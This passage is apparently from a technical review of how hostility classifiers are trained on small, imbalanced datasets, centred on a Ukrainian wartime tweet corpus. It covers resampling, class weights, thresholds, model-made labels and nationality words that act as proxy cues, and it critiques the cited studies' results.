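Undersampling and oversampling both raise the score for an uninformative tweet from 0.245 to 0.5. Undersampling deletes tweets that might have taught the model that a soldier's joke or a casualty report is not an attack. Oversampling keeps every tweet but repeats the same 500, which makes the model more likely to memorise their peculiarities.

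Guler, Laignelet and Frisiani (2019), in *Frisio41 at SemEval-2019 Task 6*, combined copying and deleting examples for a competition on Zampieri's tweets. In their tests, mostly copying worked best for deciding whether a tweet was offensive, and mostly deleting worked best for deciding what kind of target it had. They chose these mixtures with a quick, simple classifier, so the best mixture for their final neural network may have been different. They report some improvement but still describe imbalance as one of their main difficulties.

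The most detailed comparison is for Lithuanian. In *Exploring Hate Speech Detection Models for Lithuanian Language*, Mandravickaitė, Rimkienė and colleagues (2025) labelled 27,358 comments as neutral (56%), offensive (29%) or hateful (15%). They tried copying comments, deleting comments, and making variants of hostile comments by replacing words with synonyms. The scores below are weighted F1, in which each class counts in proportion to its size.

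| Dataset | LitLat BERT | Multilingual BERT | Electra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Copies added | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Comments deleted | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Synonym variants added | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Variants and copies added | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Variants added, comments deleted | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The paper's abstract attributes the 0.85 score to oversampling, but copying examples alone barely raised the score, and the large gains appeared only with the synonym variants. Weighted F1 is also a poor measure of a correction for imbalance, because the hateful class carries only 15% of the weight in the original data. The paper reports no separate score for that class.

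The bigger concern is whether variants of training comments reached the test set. Mandravickaitė and colleagues put 80% of each dataset into training, 10% into validation and 10% into testing, but do not say whether they split the comments before or after adding copies and variants. To match the neutral class, they had to multiply the hateful comments by 3.6. If they had added the copies before a random split, about 95% of the hateful test comments would have had an identical copy in the training set, and scores should have jumped. The scores in the table barely changed with copies, so the copies probably stayed out of the test set. Scores did jump with the variants, as they would if a comment and its reworded version fell on opposite sides of the split. The variants may also have improved the classifier, but the 0.85 needs confirmation on a test set of original comments only.

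Alothman and colleagues state more clearly that they resampled only the training data. They report that oversampling raised BERT's accuracy on offensive tweets from 0.80 to 0.85. This is a sizeable gain, but they do not give offensive recall after the change, which would show whether the collapse had gone. On the second task, separating targeted insults from untargeted swearing, XLNet's F1 rose from 0.90 to 0.92. The starting figure is for targeted insults, the larger class, so oversampling may have done little for the smaller one.

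### Class weights and focal loss

Instead of copying a hostile post w times, a researcher can multiply its penalty by w:

L = −Σ [w yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

The usual choice for w is n₀ / n₁, or 3.09 for the Ukrainian corpus. To work out the effect, take a group of posts that look alike to the model and suppose a share q of them is hostile. The weighted loss for the group is lowest when

p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q)

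A weight of w multiplies the odds of hostility by w. When w is 3.09, a post with a true probability of 0.30 gets a score of 0.57, and the classifier flags it. Anyone who reads these scores as probabilities will overestimate how much hostility there is.

This result assumes the model cannot separate the posts in a group. If it has memorised the training set, every penalty is close to zero, and tripling it changes little. Weighting therefore has the least effect on an overfitted model.

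Class weights can help a great deal when a model fails to detect rare classes. *Fine-Tuning BERT-Based Model for Detecting Social Media Manipulation in Low-Resource Settings* (Hromenko and Shevchenko, 2025) used 3,822 Ukrainian and Russian posts labelled for ten manipulation techniques. The task differs from detecting hostility, but the language, dataset size and imbalance make it a useful comparison. The most common technique, loaded language, appeared in 1,973 posts, and the rarest, the straw man, in 138. With ordinary cross-entropy, macro F1 on the validation posts was 0.25, and F1 was close to zero on the rare techniques. Class weights, up to 26.7 for the straw man, raised macro F1 to 0.38.

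Weighting also increased false alarms. In the final weighted model, average recall over the ten techniques was about 0.57 and average precision was 0.33. For "bandwagon" appeals, which urge people to join the majority, the model found 35% of the examples, and 86% of the posts it flagged contained no such appeal.

Focal loss, originally for finding objects in images, changes the penalty according to how difficult a post is:

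FL = −(1 − pₜ)^γ ln pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability that the model gives the correct label. With γ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Raising γ to 3 cuts the loss from 0.11 to 0.0001 for a post with a pₜ of 0.9, but only from 2.30 to 1.68 for one with a pₜ of 0.1. Easy posts, which are mostly neutral in an uneven dataset, then have almost no influence on the updates. Many versions also include a fixed weight for each class.

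Hromenko and Shevchenko got a macro F1 of only 0.27 with focal loss at their best setting, γ = 3, and suspect that the fixed weight needed more tuning. Focal loss also has a particular disadvantage for wartime posts, because it makes the model concentrate on difficult posts, including those that are difficult because annotators mislabelled them or disagreed about the label.

Training with cross-entropy does not directly maximize F1, so some researchers have tried to train on F1 more directly. F1 depends on yes-or-no decisions, which do not change smoothly as the model's parameters change, so they replace the decisions with scores. Guler and colleagues found that this did worse than cross-entropy. Hromenko and Shevchenko got an F1 of 0.34, better than unweighted cross-entropy but worse than simple class weights. On this evidence, class weights are the better starting point.

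### Adding artificial examples

Copies contain no new wording, so researchers also make altered or invented posts. One common method is back-translation, in which software translates a post into another language and back, usually rephrasing it. Hromenko and Shevchenko used it to roughly double the examples of their five rarest techniques. Results did not improve, and in one trial macro F1 fell to about 0.36.

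Their examples show why war posts are hard to translate. A Ukrainian phrase for a severe shortage of artillery shells, literally "shell hunger", became "A severe shell famine is required" in English. Translating that back into Ukrainian produced a statement that severe hunger is mandatory. A post attacking an army could lose its target in the same way but keep its offensive label.

Hofmann and colleagues used artificial text on a larger scale. They had 944 labelled YouTube comments and added 2,000 sentences that they translated into German from HateCheck, a set of short sentences for testing hate speech classifiers. They also added 1,095 comments written by GPT-4, intended for a second model that classified comments as pro-Israel, pro-Palestine or neutral.

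Some of this material probably reached the test set of the hate speech model. The team set aside 20% of the data for testing, and 20% of 944 is 189, but the results for one of their models cover 660 test items. Also, 52% of the test items were hateful, compared with 64.5% of the real comments. HateCheck has many sentences that differ only in the group they name, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. That would raise the test score and narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. The 73.9% score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model handled real comments. The team's estimates of hate speech under public and private news videos rely on this model, so they are weak evidence too.

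Researchers can avoid this by first splitting the original posts into training and test sets, then making copies or variants only from the training posts. Near-identical originals, such as several versions of one slogan, should all go in the same set.

### Moving the threshold

The cheapest correction leaves the trained model alone. By Bayes' rule, the odds that post x is hostile are

P(hostile | x) / P(neutral | x) = [P(x | hostile) / P(x | neutral)] × [π / (1 − π)]

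where π is the share of hostile posts. The first bracket is the evidence in the post, and the second is the class ratio. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

z = ln [P(x | hostile) / P(x | neutral)] + ln [π / (1 − π)]

If the hostile share changes from π₁ to π₂ and the posts within each class stay the same, only the last term changes. The corrected value is

z₂ = z₁ + ln [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] − ln [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

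The offensive share fell from 40% in Stetsenko's first round to 24.5% in the third, which lowered its log-odds from −0.41 to −1.13, a shift of −0.72. A tweet that scored 0.67 in the first round would have scored 0.50 in the third on the same evidence. Lowering the third-round threshold from 0.50 to 0.33 would cancel the shift without retraining, raising offensive recall and lowering neutral recall.

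Class weights have nearly the same effect as a lower threshold. A weight of 3.09 adds ln 3.09, or 1.13, to every z, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold to 0.245. The two methods can differ because weights also change what the model learns during a short training run. Hromenko and Shevchenko apparently tuned thresholds only after adopting class weights, so it is hard to know how much of the rise from 0.25 to 0.38 a lower threshold alone would have produced.

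XLNet may also have beaten BERT only because of where the threshold of 0.5 fell. Suppose each model's z values form two bell curves of equal width, one for offensive tweets and one for neutral tweets. The recalls then imply that the curves' centres are 1.67 standard deviations apart for BERT and 1.69 for XLNet, so the models may have been equally good at ranking offensive tweets above neutral ones. Average precision, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, would have helped to settle this, but Alothman and colleagues do not report it.

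Under the same assumption, Stetsenko's models improved while their recall on offensive tweets fell. From the first round to the third, the distance rose from about 1.4 to 1.9 for RoBERTa, from 1.3 to 1.9 for ELECTRA with the dense layer, and from 1.5 to 2.2 for ELECTRA with BiLSTM. The distance for DistilBERT was 0.8, so a lower threshold would have caught more offensive tweets but would not have made it a good classifier.

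A threshold can overfit the posts it is chosen on. Hromenko and Shevchenko searched the validation posts for the best threshold for each of their ten techniques. This raised F1 slightly on those posts, but macro F1 on the test posts fell by about 0.04, so they went back to 0.5 for all ten. The validation set had only about 28 examples of the straw man technique, and a threshold that suits so few posts can easily be wrong for new ones. A single threshold chosen on 100 offensive tweets would be safer. The log-odds formula requires no search, but it depends on a good estimate of the new hostile share. It also assumes that the posts within each class stay the same, which often fails when a model moves from war hashtags to ordinary traffic.

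### What more examples would add

Oversampling would give the Ukrainian corpus 1,543 offensive rows but still only 500 distinct offensive tweets. If none of those tweets expresses abuse as a polite request for another night of shelling, the copies won't add an example. Class weights and focal loss make existing tweets count more in training, and a new threshold changes how many tweets the model flags. Synonym replacement can turn "burn in hell" into "rot in hell", but not into a sneer about a list of the dead. A language model could write such a sneer, but only if someone thought to ask for it, and the result might not resemble what people post.

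A model may learn little about a class that mixes different kinds of examples. In Alothman and colleagues' third task, which used Zampieri's target labels, one class covered targets other than individuals and groups, such as organisations and events. It had 395 training tweets, more than three times the total number of offensive tweets in Stetsenko's first round, yet neither BERT nor XLNet correctly identified any of its 35 test tweets. Scarcity probably contributed, but the class also covers many kinds of target, each with few examples.

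Few-shot prompting gives a large language model a handful of labelled examples in its prompt. Because the model's pretraining data contains many kinds of hostility, this may help it detect some that are missing from a small corpus. Mandravickaitė and colleagues tried few-shot prompting on 150 Lithuanian comments, 50 from each class. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, scored a weighted F1 of 0.70, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.51. A fine-tuned Lithuanian model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.75.

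The fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 0.74 and GPT-4o had 0.70, a difference of six comments out of 150 that could easily be due to chance. The team does not state whether it kept those 150 comments out of the fine-tuning data. The commercial models are now several generations old, so the result underestimates what few-shot prompting can do today.

The results of prompting also vary randomly, and *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) lists the choice and order of examples among the causes. But a small corpus may affect prompting less than fine-tuning. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) suggests that cutting the labelled data to 1,000 examples could make fine-tuning less stable while hardly affecting prompting, since a prompt contains only a few examples.

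That would also free most of the labelled posts for testing. With nearly all 500 offensive tweets in the test set, a recall of 0.83 would have an interval of about 0.79 to 0.86, instead of 0.64 to 0.93.

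## Labels made by models

A team with too few labelled posts can have a model label more of them. A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns and that the team then uses as if a person had given it. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the posts that people have labelled.
2. Use it to score the unlabelled posts.
3. Accept its label where the score is close to 0 or 1.
4. Ask people to check the posts with scores near the threshold, or leave those posts out.
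5. Retrain on the larger set, and repeat from step 2 if any posts remain.

A classifier can learn something new from labels made by an earlier classifier. Suppose the hand-labelled posts include the insult "bastards" but not the newer insult "orcs". The first classifier will probably give a post with both words a high score because of "bastards". Once that post is added to the training set, the next classifier has an example of "orcs" in a hostile post. Posts that the first classifier labels wrongly are added to the training set too.

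### The second and third rounds of the Ukrainian war corpus

Stetsenko was unsure of her first model's scores for the 700 second-round tweets, so three annotators checked them all. She then retrained on 80% of the 1,000 tweets that people had read and used one of the new models, ELECTRA with a dense layer, to score the remaining 1,043. This time the annotators checked only tweets that scored between 0.40 and 0.55.

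The second round needed fewer readers than the first, but three people still read every tweet. Most of the protection from distressing material came in the third round. Checking all 1,043 tweets would have taken 3,129 readings. The window probably avoided a large share of these, but the paper does not report how many tweets fell inside it.

A tweet scoring 0.56 became offensive, and one scoring 0.39 became neutral, without anyone reading it. On its test tweets, the scoring model had missed 18% of the offensive ones and wrongly flagged 22% of the neutral ones. If a fifth of the 1,043 tweets were offensive, those rates would produce about 220 wrong labels before any checking.

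The class counts suggest that the model behaved differently on the new tweets. The second-round recall and F1 scores are consistent only if about 33% to 39% of the test tweets were offensive. If the same was true of all 1,000 tweets, only 110 to 170 of the last 1,043 can have a final label of offensive, because the whole corpus has 500. But a model that wrongly flags 22% of neutral tweets would flag about 230 of the 1,043 even if none were offensive. The annotators may have overturned many of those labels, or the last batch may have been milder and easier to classify. Reading 100 random tweets from outside the window would have helped to settle this, and would have taken 300 readings.

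### Why confident mistakes survive

A review window selects the tweets that a classifier scores near 0.5, which are often not the ones it gets wrong. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. When those trained on human labels made a mistake, they gave the wrong label an average probability of 0.63 to 0.70. A typical mistake would therefore score about 0.35 or 0.65, just outside a window like Stetsenko's.

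Retraining then reinforces the mistake. Suppose "That village deserves another night of shelling" scores 0.10. It gets the pseudo-label 0, and training on that gap of 0.10 lowers the score further. If a person had labelled the tweet offensive, the gap would have been 0.90 and training would have raised the score. After training on the pseudo-label, the next classifier will probably be more confident that such sentences are neutral, so they are less likely to reach a reviewer.

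### Whether the reviewers were anchored

Stetsenko reports a final Fleiss' kappa of 0.814, up from 0.384 in the first round. Part of the rise must come from using a smaller, hand-picked group of annotators, but the annotators were also checking labels suggested by a model. An annotator who is unsure about a tweet may accept the suggestion, and two annotators who do this will agree without having judged the tweet independently.

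A little anchoring would be enough to produce the reported kappa of 0.814. The two linguists in that group had a kappa of 0.625 when they worked without suggestions. With 60% of tweets neutral, that means they agreed on about 82% of them. If the model's suggestions had settled half of their disagreements, agreement would have risen to 91% and kappa to 0.81. Practice or easier tweets could have had the same effect, so this doesn't prove that anchoring happened. It is also unclear which tweets the 0.814 covers, because the annotators read only some of the last batch.

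Hiding the suggestions for a random 100 tweets would have shown how much they affected the labels. Researchers can also hide them altogether. Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026), in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, used GPT-5 to find posts worth annotating but never showed its labels to the two annotators, whose average kappa was 0.643.

### Testing against a model's labels

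Pseudo-labels do more damage in a test set than in a training set, because a classifier scores higher on the test if it repeats the earlier model's mistakes. Suppose a test set has 100 tweets. People labelled 50 of them correctly, and an earlier model labelled the other 50 and got 10 wrong. Classifier A repeats all 50 of the earlier model's labels. Classifier B corrects eight of the 10 mistakes but mislabels three of the other 40 tweets.

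| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the human-labelled tweets | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Matches the earlier model's labels | 50 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Correct on those same tweets | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Reported accuracy | 90% | 84% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 90% |

The reported scores put the worse classifier first. They penalise B for each of the eight mistakes it corrected.

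About half of Stetsenko's third-round test tweets probably came from the batch that ELECTRA with the dense layer had labelled. All three of her final models also trained on that model's labels, which could have raised all their scores. Any advantage ELECTRA with the dense layer had was too small to give it the highest F1. Other researchers can't repeat the comparison on human labels alone, because the published corpus does not mark which labels people checked.

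### Translated, keyword-made and crowdsourced labels

Researchers without Ukrainian annotators have other options. In *Toxicity Classification in Ukrainian*, Dementieva, Khylenko and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of training data. They counted a text as toxic if it contained obscene language, whatever its message, so a call to shell a village would be non-toxic if it contained no obscene language.

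The first dataset consists of labelled English comments translated into Ukrainian with software. In the second, every Ukrainian tweet containing a word from a list of obscenities was labelled toxic, and the non-toxic examples were tweets without those words, plus sentences from news and fiction. The third consists of tweets labelled by paid crowd workers who had passed a Ukrainian language test. The same multilingual encoder was fine-tuned on each dataset and tested on all three. The table shows F1, which appears to be the average over the two classes.

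| Training data | Training texts | Translated test | Keyword test | Crowdsourced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 24,616 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Keyword | 12,606 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Crowdsourced | 3,000 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The keyword model's score of 0.99 shows only that it learned the rule used to label its data. On the crowdsourced tweets, half of which were toxic, its accuracy was 57%. Its precision, recall and F1 on those tweets are consistent only if it gave more than nine in ten of them the same label, but they don't show which label. If it was "toxic", the model may have learned to distinguish tweets from news and fiction. If it was "non-toxic", the crowd workers probably recognised many obscenities that were missing from the list.

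The translated data did better on the crowdsourced tweets, at 0.67, and required no Ukrainian annotators beyond three native speakers who checked samples of the translations. But some comments that were toxic in English were no longer toxic in Ukrainian and still kept their labels. Dementieva, Khylenko and Groh (2024) warn in a follow-up, *Cross-lingual Text Classification Transfer*, that such data may also fail to reflect how Ukrainians now write online. English comments collected before the invasion won't contain slang that arose from it.

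The crowdsourced data gave the best results on real tweets, even though it had the fewest training texts. But its score of 0.99 is much too optimistic for wartime posts, because recognising an obscene word is far easier than deciding whether a death wish against soldiers is an attack.

### Large language models as annotators

A team can also prompt a large language model to label a whole collection and then train a smaller, cheaper classifier on the result.

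In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models classify the same texts using the same written instructions. Recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that divided the researchers, and clearer instructions increased agreement among both models and researchers. So a model is not necessarily wrong when its label differs from a human's.

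The comparison somewhat favoured the models because GPT-5.5 helped to write the instructions and the researchers did not discuss difficult cases, which a trained annotation team would do. The researchers got similar results with the original, more detailed instructions from three studies, so GPT-5.5's help with the instructions is a less serious concern.

#### Human and model labels on TikTok

In the TikTok study, Hakimi and colleagues tested whether model labels also produce good classifiers. They collected 277,902 German comments from the accounts of six political parties and used a language model to pick out the 25,974 that concerned immigration. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these, and the team reserved 1,200 of that 5,000 for development and testing. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974. The team trained four encoders on different sets of labels and tested them against the crowd's majority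 labels. The table shows macro F1, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Encoder | 3,800 human labels ($316) | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels ($4) | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

With the same number of labels, classifiers trained on human and GPT-5.2 labels performed nearly equally on three of the four encoders. Classifiers trained on the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels did better than those trained on human labels on three encoders, and the labels cost about a tenth as much. This is strong evidence for using model labels in training, particularly because the test measured agreement with people, which should have favoured the classifiers trained on human labels.

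The team also tried four active learning methods, but none reliably beat choosing comments at random, whether people or a model supplied the labels. The first filter had already removed off-topic comments, so active learning might still help with unfiltered posts.

The wording of the task mattered more. The successful prompt asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed those groups negatively. Given one broad question, GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of the comments hostile instead of 21.8%, and classifiers trained on 3,800 of those labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower. People also had difficulty with a single question, reaching a kappa of only 0.175 in a pilot.

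Even with two questions, GPT-5.2 labelled comments about border control as hostile more often than the crowd workers did, by 49 percentage points. This barely affected the overall scores, but a platform that used the classifier could remove criticism of a policy as if it were hatred of a group. The classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when wrong. In 11% to 39% of their errors, they gave the wrong label a probability above 0.90, compared with 2% to 14% for the classifiers trained on human labels, so a check of uncertain labels would find fewer of these errors.

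#### How much the prompt changes the labels

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label 3,000 tweets from Davidson's corpus under 12 task designs. The designs used the same definitions but varied in whether a model judged offensive language and hate speech together or separately, whether it saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence.

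The median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of one design with the same model, 0.76 between two designs, and 0.54 between a model and the human majority. A team that checks its labels only by rerunning the same prompt could easily overestimate how reliable they are.

The share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the combinations of model and design. Much of that spread came from the models, since GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and the older GPT-4o-mini averaged 39.8%. Even showing tweets in batches lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average. Human labels also change with the layout of the task, but less. The standard deviation across five versions of the human task was 2.7 points for hate speech and 3.3 for offensive language, compared with 5.1 and 4.6 across six comparable model designs.

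The models' stated confidence predicted whether a model would repeat its own label better than it predicted whether a person would agree with that label. Asking for confidence also raised the share of posts labelled offensive by 2.3 points. A more useful check is to label a few hundred posts under several reasonable designs and have people read the ones whose labels change, though this misses any mistake that all the designs share.

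#### Party names as a cue

One such shared mistake could come from what a model associates with a political side. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) repeated an experiment in which people had judged whether 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos were positive, negative or neutral about immigration. They gave each of four language models every statement five times, once with no party named and once with each of four parties inserted.

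When statements were otherwise identical, naming the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to choose the label "positive", and naming the far-right Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to choose "negative". Human coders had also reacted to those two parties, but only the models reacted to the two centrist ones as well. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. On another 200 statements, mostly about less divisive subjects, the researchers found no systematic difference between parties.

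The models date from 2024 or earlier, and party names may affect newer ones less. The task was closer to detecting stance than hostility, and a party name can legitimately help interpret a vague statement. Deleting names would work poorly for hostile posts, because the name may identify the target. But a team labelling wartime tweets could copy the experiment by swapping "Russian" and "Ukrainian" in otherwise identical posts. If the written definition treats the two groups alike, the labels should rarely change.

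#### Labelling 2.86 million posts

Language models make it possible to label far more posts than people could read. Gerard and colleagues labelled 2.86 million posts from TikTok, Truth Social and Twitter during the 2024 US election for six ways of expressing hostility to a group:

- setting the group apart from "us";
- presenting it as a threat;
- blaming it for society's problems;
- expressing contempt for it;
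- denying its members' humanity;
- calling for harmful action against it.

They chose Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, after comparing five models on 600 human-labelled examples. Its average recall was 0.93 and its precision 0.70. That precision may not hold for the full collection, because 44% of the test examples were positive, while Qwen labelled only about 0.2% to 3% of posts positive for each category.

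Qwen wrongly flagged 17 of the 39 negative examples (44%) for blame. It flagged only about 0.2% of posts for blame in the full collection, so the negative examples must have been much harder than ordinary posts. The test therefore can't show how many of the flagged posts in the full collection really blamed a group. People could estimate this directly by reading a random sample of a few hundred flagged posts.

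The strongest relationship in the results was that posts setting a group apart also tended to present it as a threat. Gerard's team found that the main relationships held when they added errors to the labels. But if Qwen tends to apply the threat label whenever it labels a post as setting a group apart, its errors in the two categories would occur together, and some of the relationship would come from Qwen's labelling.

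#### Applying this to Ukrainian

Results in English and German may not carry over to languages with less training data. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026), 17 models labelled 5,000 Bangla comments with six labels. F1 was often below 0.45, and larger models were not consistently better. Some labels changed when the prompt told the model to answer as a woman instead of a man, or as a member of another group. In the Ukrainian toxicity study, prompting Mistral gave an F1 of only 0.52 on the crowdsourced tweets. Mistral was a small model from 2023, and most of the models in the Bangla study were at least a year old by 2026, so current models would need new tests.

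At the TikTok study's prices, a language model could label all 2,043 tweets in the Ukrainian war corpus for about $2. A better reason to use one is that nobody would have to read distressing tweets to create training data. People would still need to label a test set without seeing any model's suggestions, as Stetsenko's volunteers have already done for 300 tweets.

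## What classifiers use as signs of hostility

A classifier can learn to treat a word as a sign of hostility just because many hostile training posts contain it. If the word is not itself hostile, it is called a proxy cue. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives a similar example from film reviews. A classifier may treat the name Spielberg as a sign of a positive review because many of his films are well reviewed, although the name itself is not praise. In a corpus of Ukrainian wartime tweets, the word for Russians is the obvious candidate for a proxy cue.

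### How a harmless word gains weight

Suppose 227 tweets in a corpus the size of Stetsenko's contain the word "Russians". The counts in the first two rows are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Offensive | Neutral | Share offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "Russians" | 150 | 77 | 66% |
| Without "Russians" | 350 | 1,466 | 19% |
| All tweets | 500 | 1,543 | 24.5% |

The word occurs in 30% of the offensive tweets and 5% of the neutral ones, so its presence multiplies the odds that a tweet is offensive by six. In log-odds, for a tweet about which the classifier knows nothing else, this gives

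z = ln(0.30 / 0.05) + ln(500 / 1,543) = 1.79 − 1.13 = 0.66

The sigmoid turns that into a score of 0.66. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag all 227 tweets, including one that reads only "Three Russians surrendered at the bridge this morning". Using the word still lowers the average penalty on the training tweets from 0.56 to 0.51, so training pushes the model towards using it.

A classifier that also recognises insults relies less on the word, but the word still helps it detect offensive tweets that contain no insult. The word may therefore have the most influence on politely worded posts, which contain little other evidence.

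A hashtag search that finds mostly one side's abuse can easily produce counts like these, and annotators can make them more lopsided. In their survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) trace such word associations to both sampling and annotation.

To see how common proxy cues are among the most influential words, Wang and Culotta trained simple word-counting classifiers on toxic comments and toxic tweets. Annotators then judged whether some of the words with the largest weights were genuine, meaning that they should help decide the label, all else being equal. They rejected 40 of 113 words from the comments and 72 of 117 from the tweets. An encoder reads words in context and may depend less on such words, but it is also trained to use whatever helps predict the label.

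### The word lists of the Ukrainian war corpus

Stetsenko lists the 25 most frequent words in each class, translated into English, with a percentage for each. The percentages in each list add up to roughly 100, so they seem to be shares of the 25 words' combined uses, not shares of tweets. Stetsenko counts all grammatical forms of a word together.

| Word | Offensive tweets | Neutral tweets |
|---|---|---|
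| Russians | 29.9% | Not listed |
| Ukraine | 13.9% | 29.3% |
| Armed Forces of Ukraine | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| War | 5.1% | 11.6% |
| Glory | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| Rockets | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| Putin | 3.2% | Not listed |
| Russia | Not listed | 11.6% |

Six forms of "Russians" appear in the offensive list, and the most frequent of them leads it. The Armed Forces of Ukraine rank high in both lists. The top five offensive words contain no profanity, as Stetsenko points out. (Her text names "Russia" as the word that dominates the offensive tweets, but her list has "Russians", and hostility towards a people is a different matter from hostility towards a state.)

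The lists don't give the counts needed to calculate log-odds, but they do allow a rough lower limit on the difference between the classes. The most frequent form of "Russians" has a 9.9% share of the offensive list, and the least frequent word on the neutral list has 2.1%. If the top 25 words make up a similar share of all the text in both classes, that form is at least 4.7 times as common in offensive tweets.

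Some of that difference may reflect real hostility, because Ukrainians have contemptuous words for Russians, such as "rusnia", as well as the ordinary one. A classifier that flagged "rusnia" would be detecting an insult, but an English list that translates all these words as "Russians" would hide the distinction.

Cues can also lower a tweet's hostility score. "Glory" and "victory" are more typical of the neutral tweets, so a tweet that praises the army and then calls for a village to burn might score lower because of the praise.

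Word counts show only that a model could have used a shortcut. Stetsenko did not test which words her models relied on. She removed hashtags, emojis, links and usernames from the text before the second and third rounds, so those models could not use RussiaIsATerroristState as a cue, but the word "Russians" remained.

### Nationality and group names

A Danish classifier learned to treat a word for a nationality as a sign of offensive language. In *Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection for Danish*, Sigurbergsson and Derczynski (2019) trained several models on 2,879 comments from Reddit and Facebook, 352 of them offensive. The best model, a simple logistic regression, wrongly flagged "quite a few" comments containing *svensken* ("the Swede"). The researchers attributed this to the many insults against Swedes in the training data, but didn't report how many comments were affected. Their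 English classifier made a similar mistake with "she", which it associated with offensiveness more often than "he".

Classifiers can treat a word as a sign of hostility even if it doesn't name a group. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) report that Michael Wiegand and colleagues found "football" and "commentator" among the words most strongly linked to the hateful class of a dataset in a 2019 study, and blamed the narrow way the dataset's makers had chosen posts.

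Jin and colleagues ran a more controlled test of group names. They filled each of 333 sentence templates, such as "I hate [group]", with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They compared each sentence's score with the median for its template. All the classifiers they tested gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower ones to sentences about women and disabled people. The largest effect, about 34 percentage points for Black people, was in ToxDect-roberta, a model whose developers had trained it specifically to reduce this kind of bias.

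The next table shows how three of the classifiers did on more varied sentences written by GPT-3.5. Perspective here means the version that scores attacks on identity, and Llama Guard 3 is a Meta language model that checks whether content is safe. Each cell gives precision, then recall, on hateful sentences.

| Group | ToxDect-roberta | Perspective | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.71 / 0.25 | 0.98 / 0.62 | 1.00 / 0.83 |
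| Disabled people | 0.82 / 0.23 | 0.98 / 0.55 | 0.99 / 0.93 |
| Immigrants | 0.95 / 0.36 | 0.99 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.79 |
| Muslims | 0.84 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Black people | 0.70 / 0.96 | 0.84 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.98 |

ToxDect-roberta missed three quarters of the hateful sentences about women but almost none about Muslims. The gaps between groups were much smaller for Llama Guard, and its 8-billion-parameter version was less affected by group names than the 1-billion one. The problem therefore seems to shrink as models improve, although even the larger version missed a fifth of the hateful sentences about immigrants.

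The performance of more recent general-purpose models also varies by group. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, prompted eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to detect hate against ten groups. On average, the models were best at ranking hateful posts above others when the posts were about LGBTQ+ people (0.69, where 0.5 is chance) and worst when they were about women (0.57). The largest Gemma model caught 96% of the hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people, with a precision of 0.59, and 60% of those about Christians, with a precision of 0.71. Half of the test posts were hateful. If that was also true within each group, the model wrongly flagged about two thirds of the harmless posts about LGBTQ+ people and a quarter of those about Christians.

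Those posts differed in more than the group they were about, so this result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the results from Jin's templates. The largest of the eight models has 32 billion parameters, and leading commercial models may do better. Neither study compared Russians with Ukrainians or Israelis with Palestinians, so we can't tell from them how much a wartime classifier would depend on nationality.

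### Leaders' names, military words and swearing

In *ANDES at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, Pérez, Arango and Luque (2020) describe a version of BERT that they entered in a competition on detecting offensive language in five languages. On the English tweets it had a macro F1 of 0.90, and most of its errors were false alarms. They examined a couple of these and found that the words "Trump", "disgusting" and "racist" had raised the model's offensiveness score. People use "disgusting" and "racist" to insult others, but also to object to abuse. "Trump" is a clearer proxy cue, since a name doesn't indicate the tone of a post.

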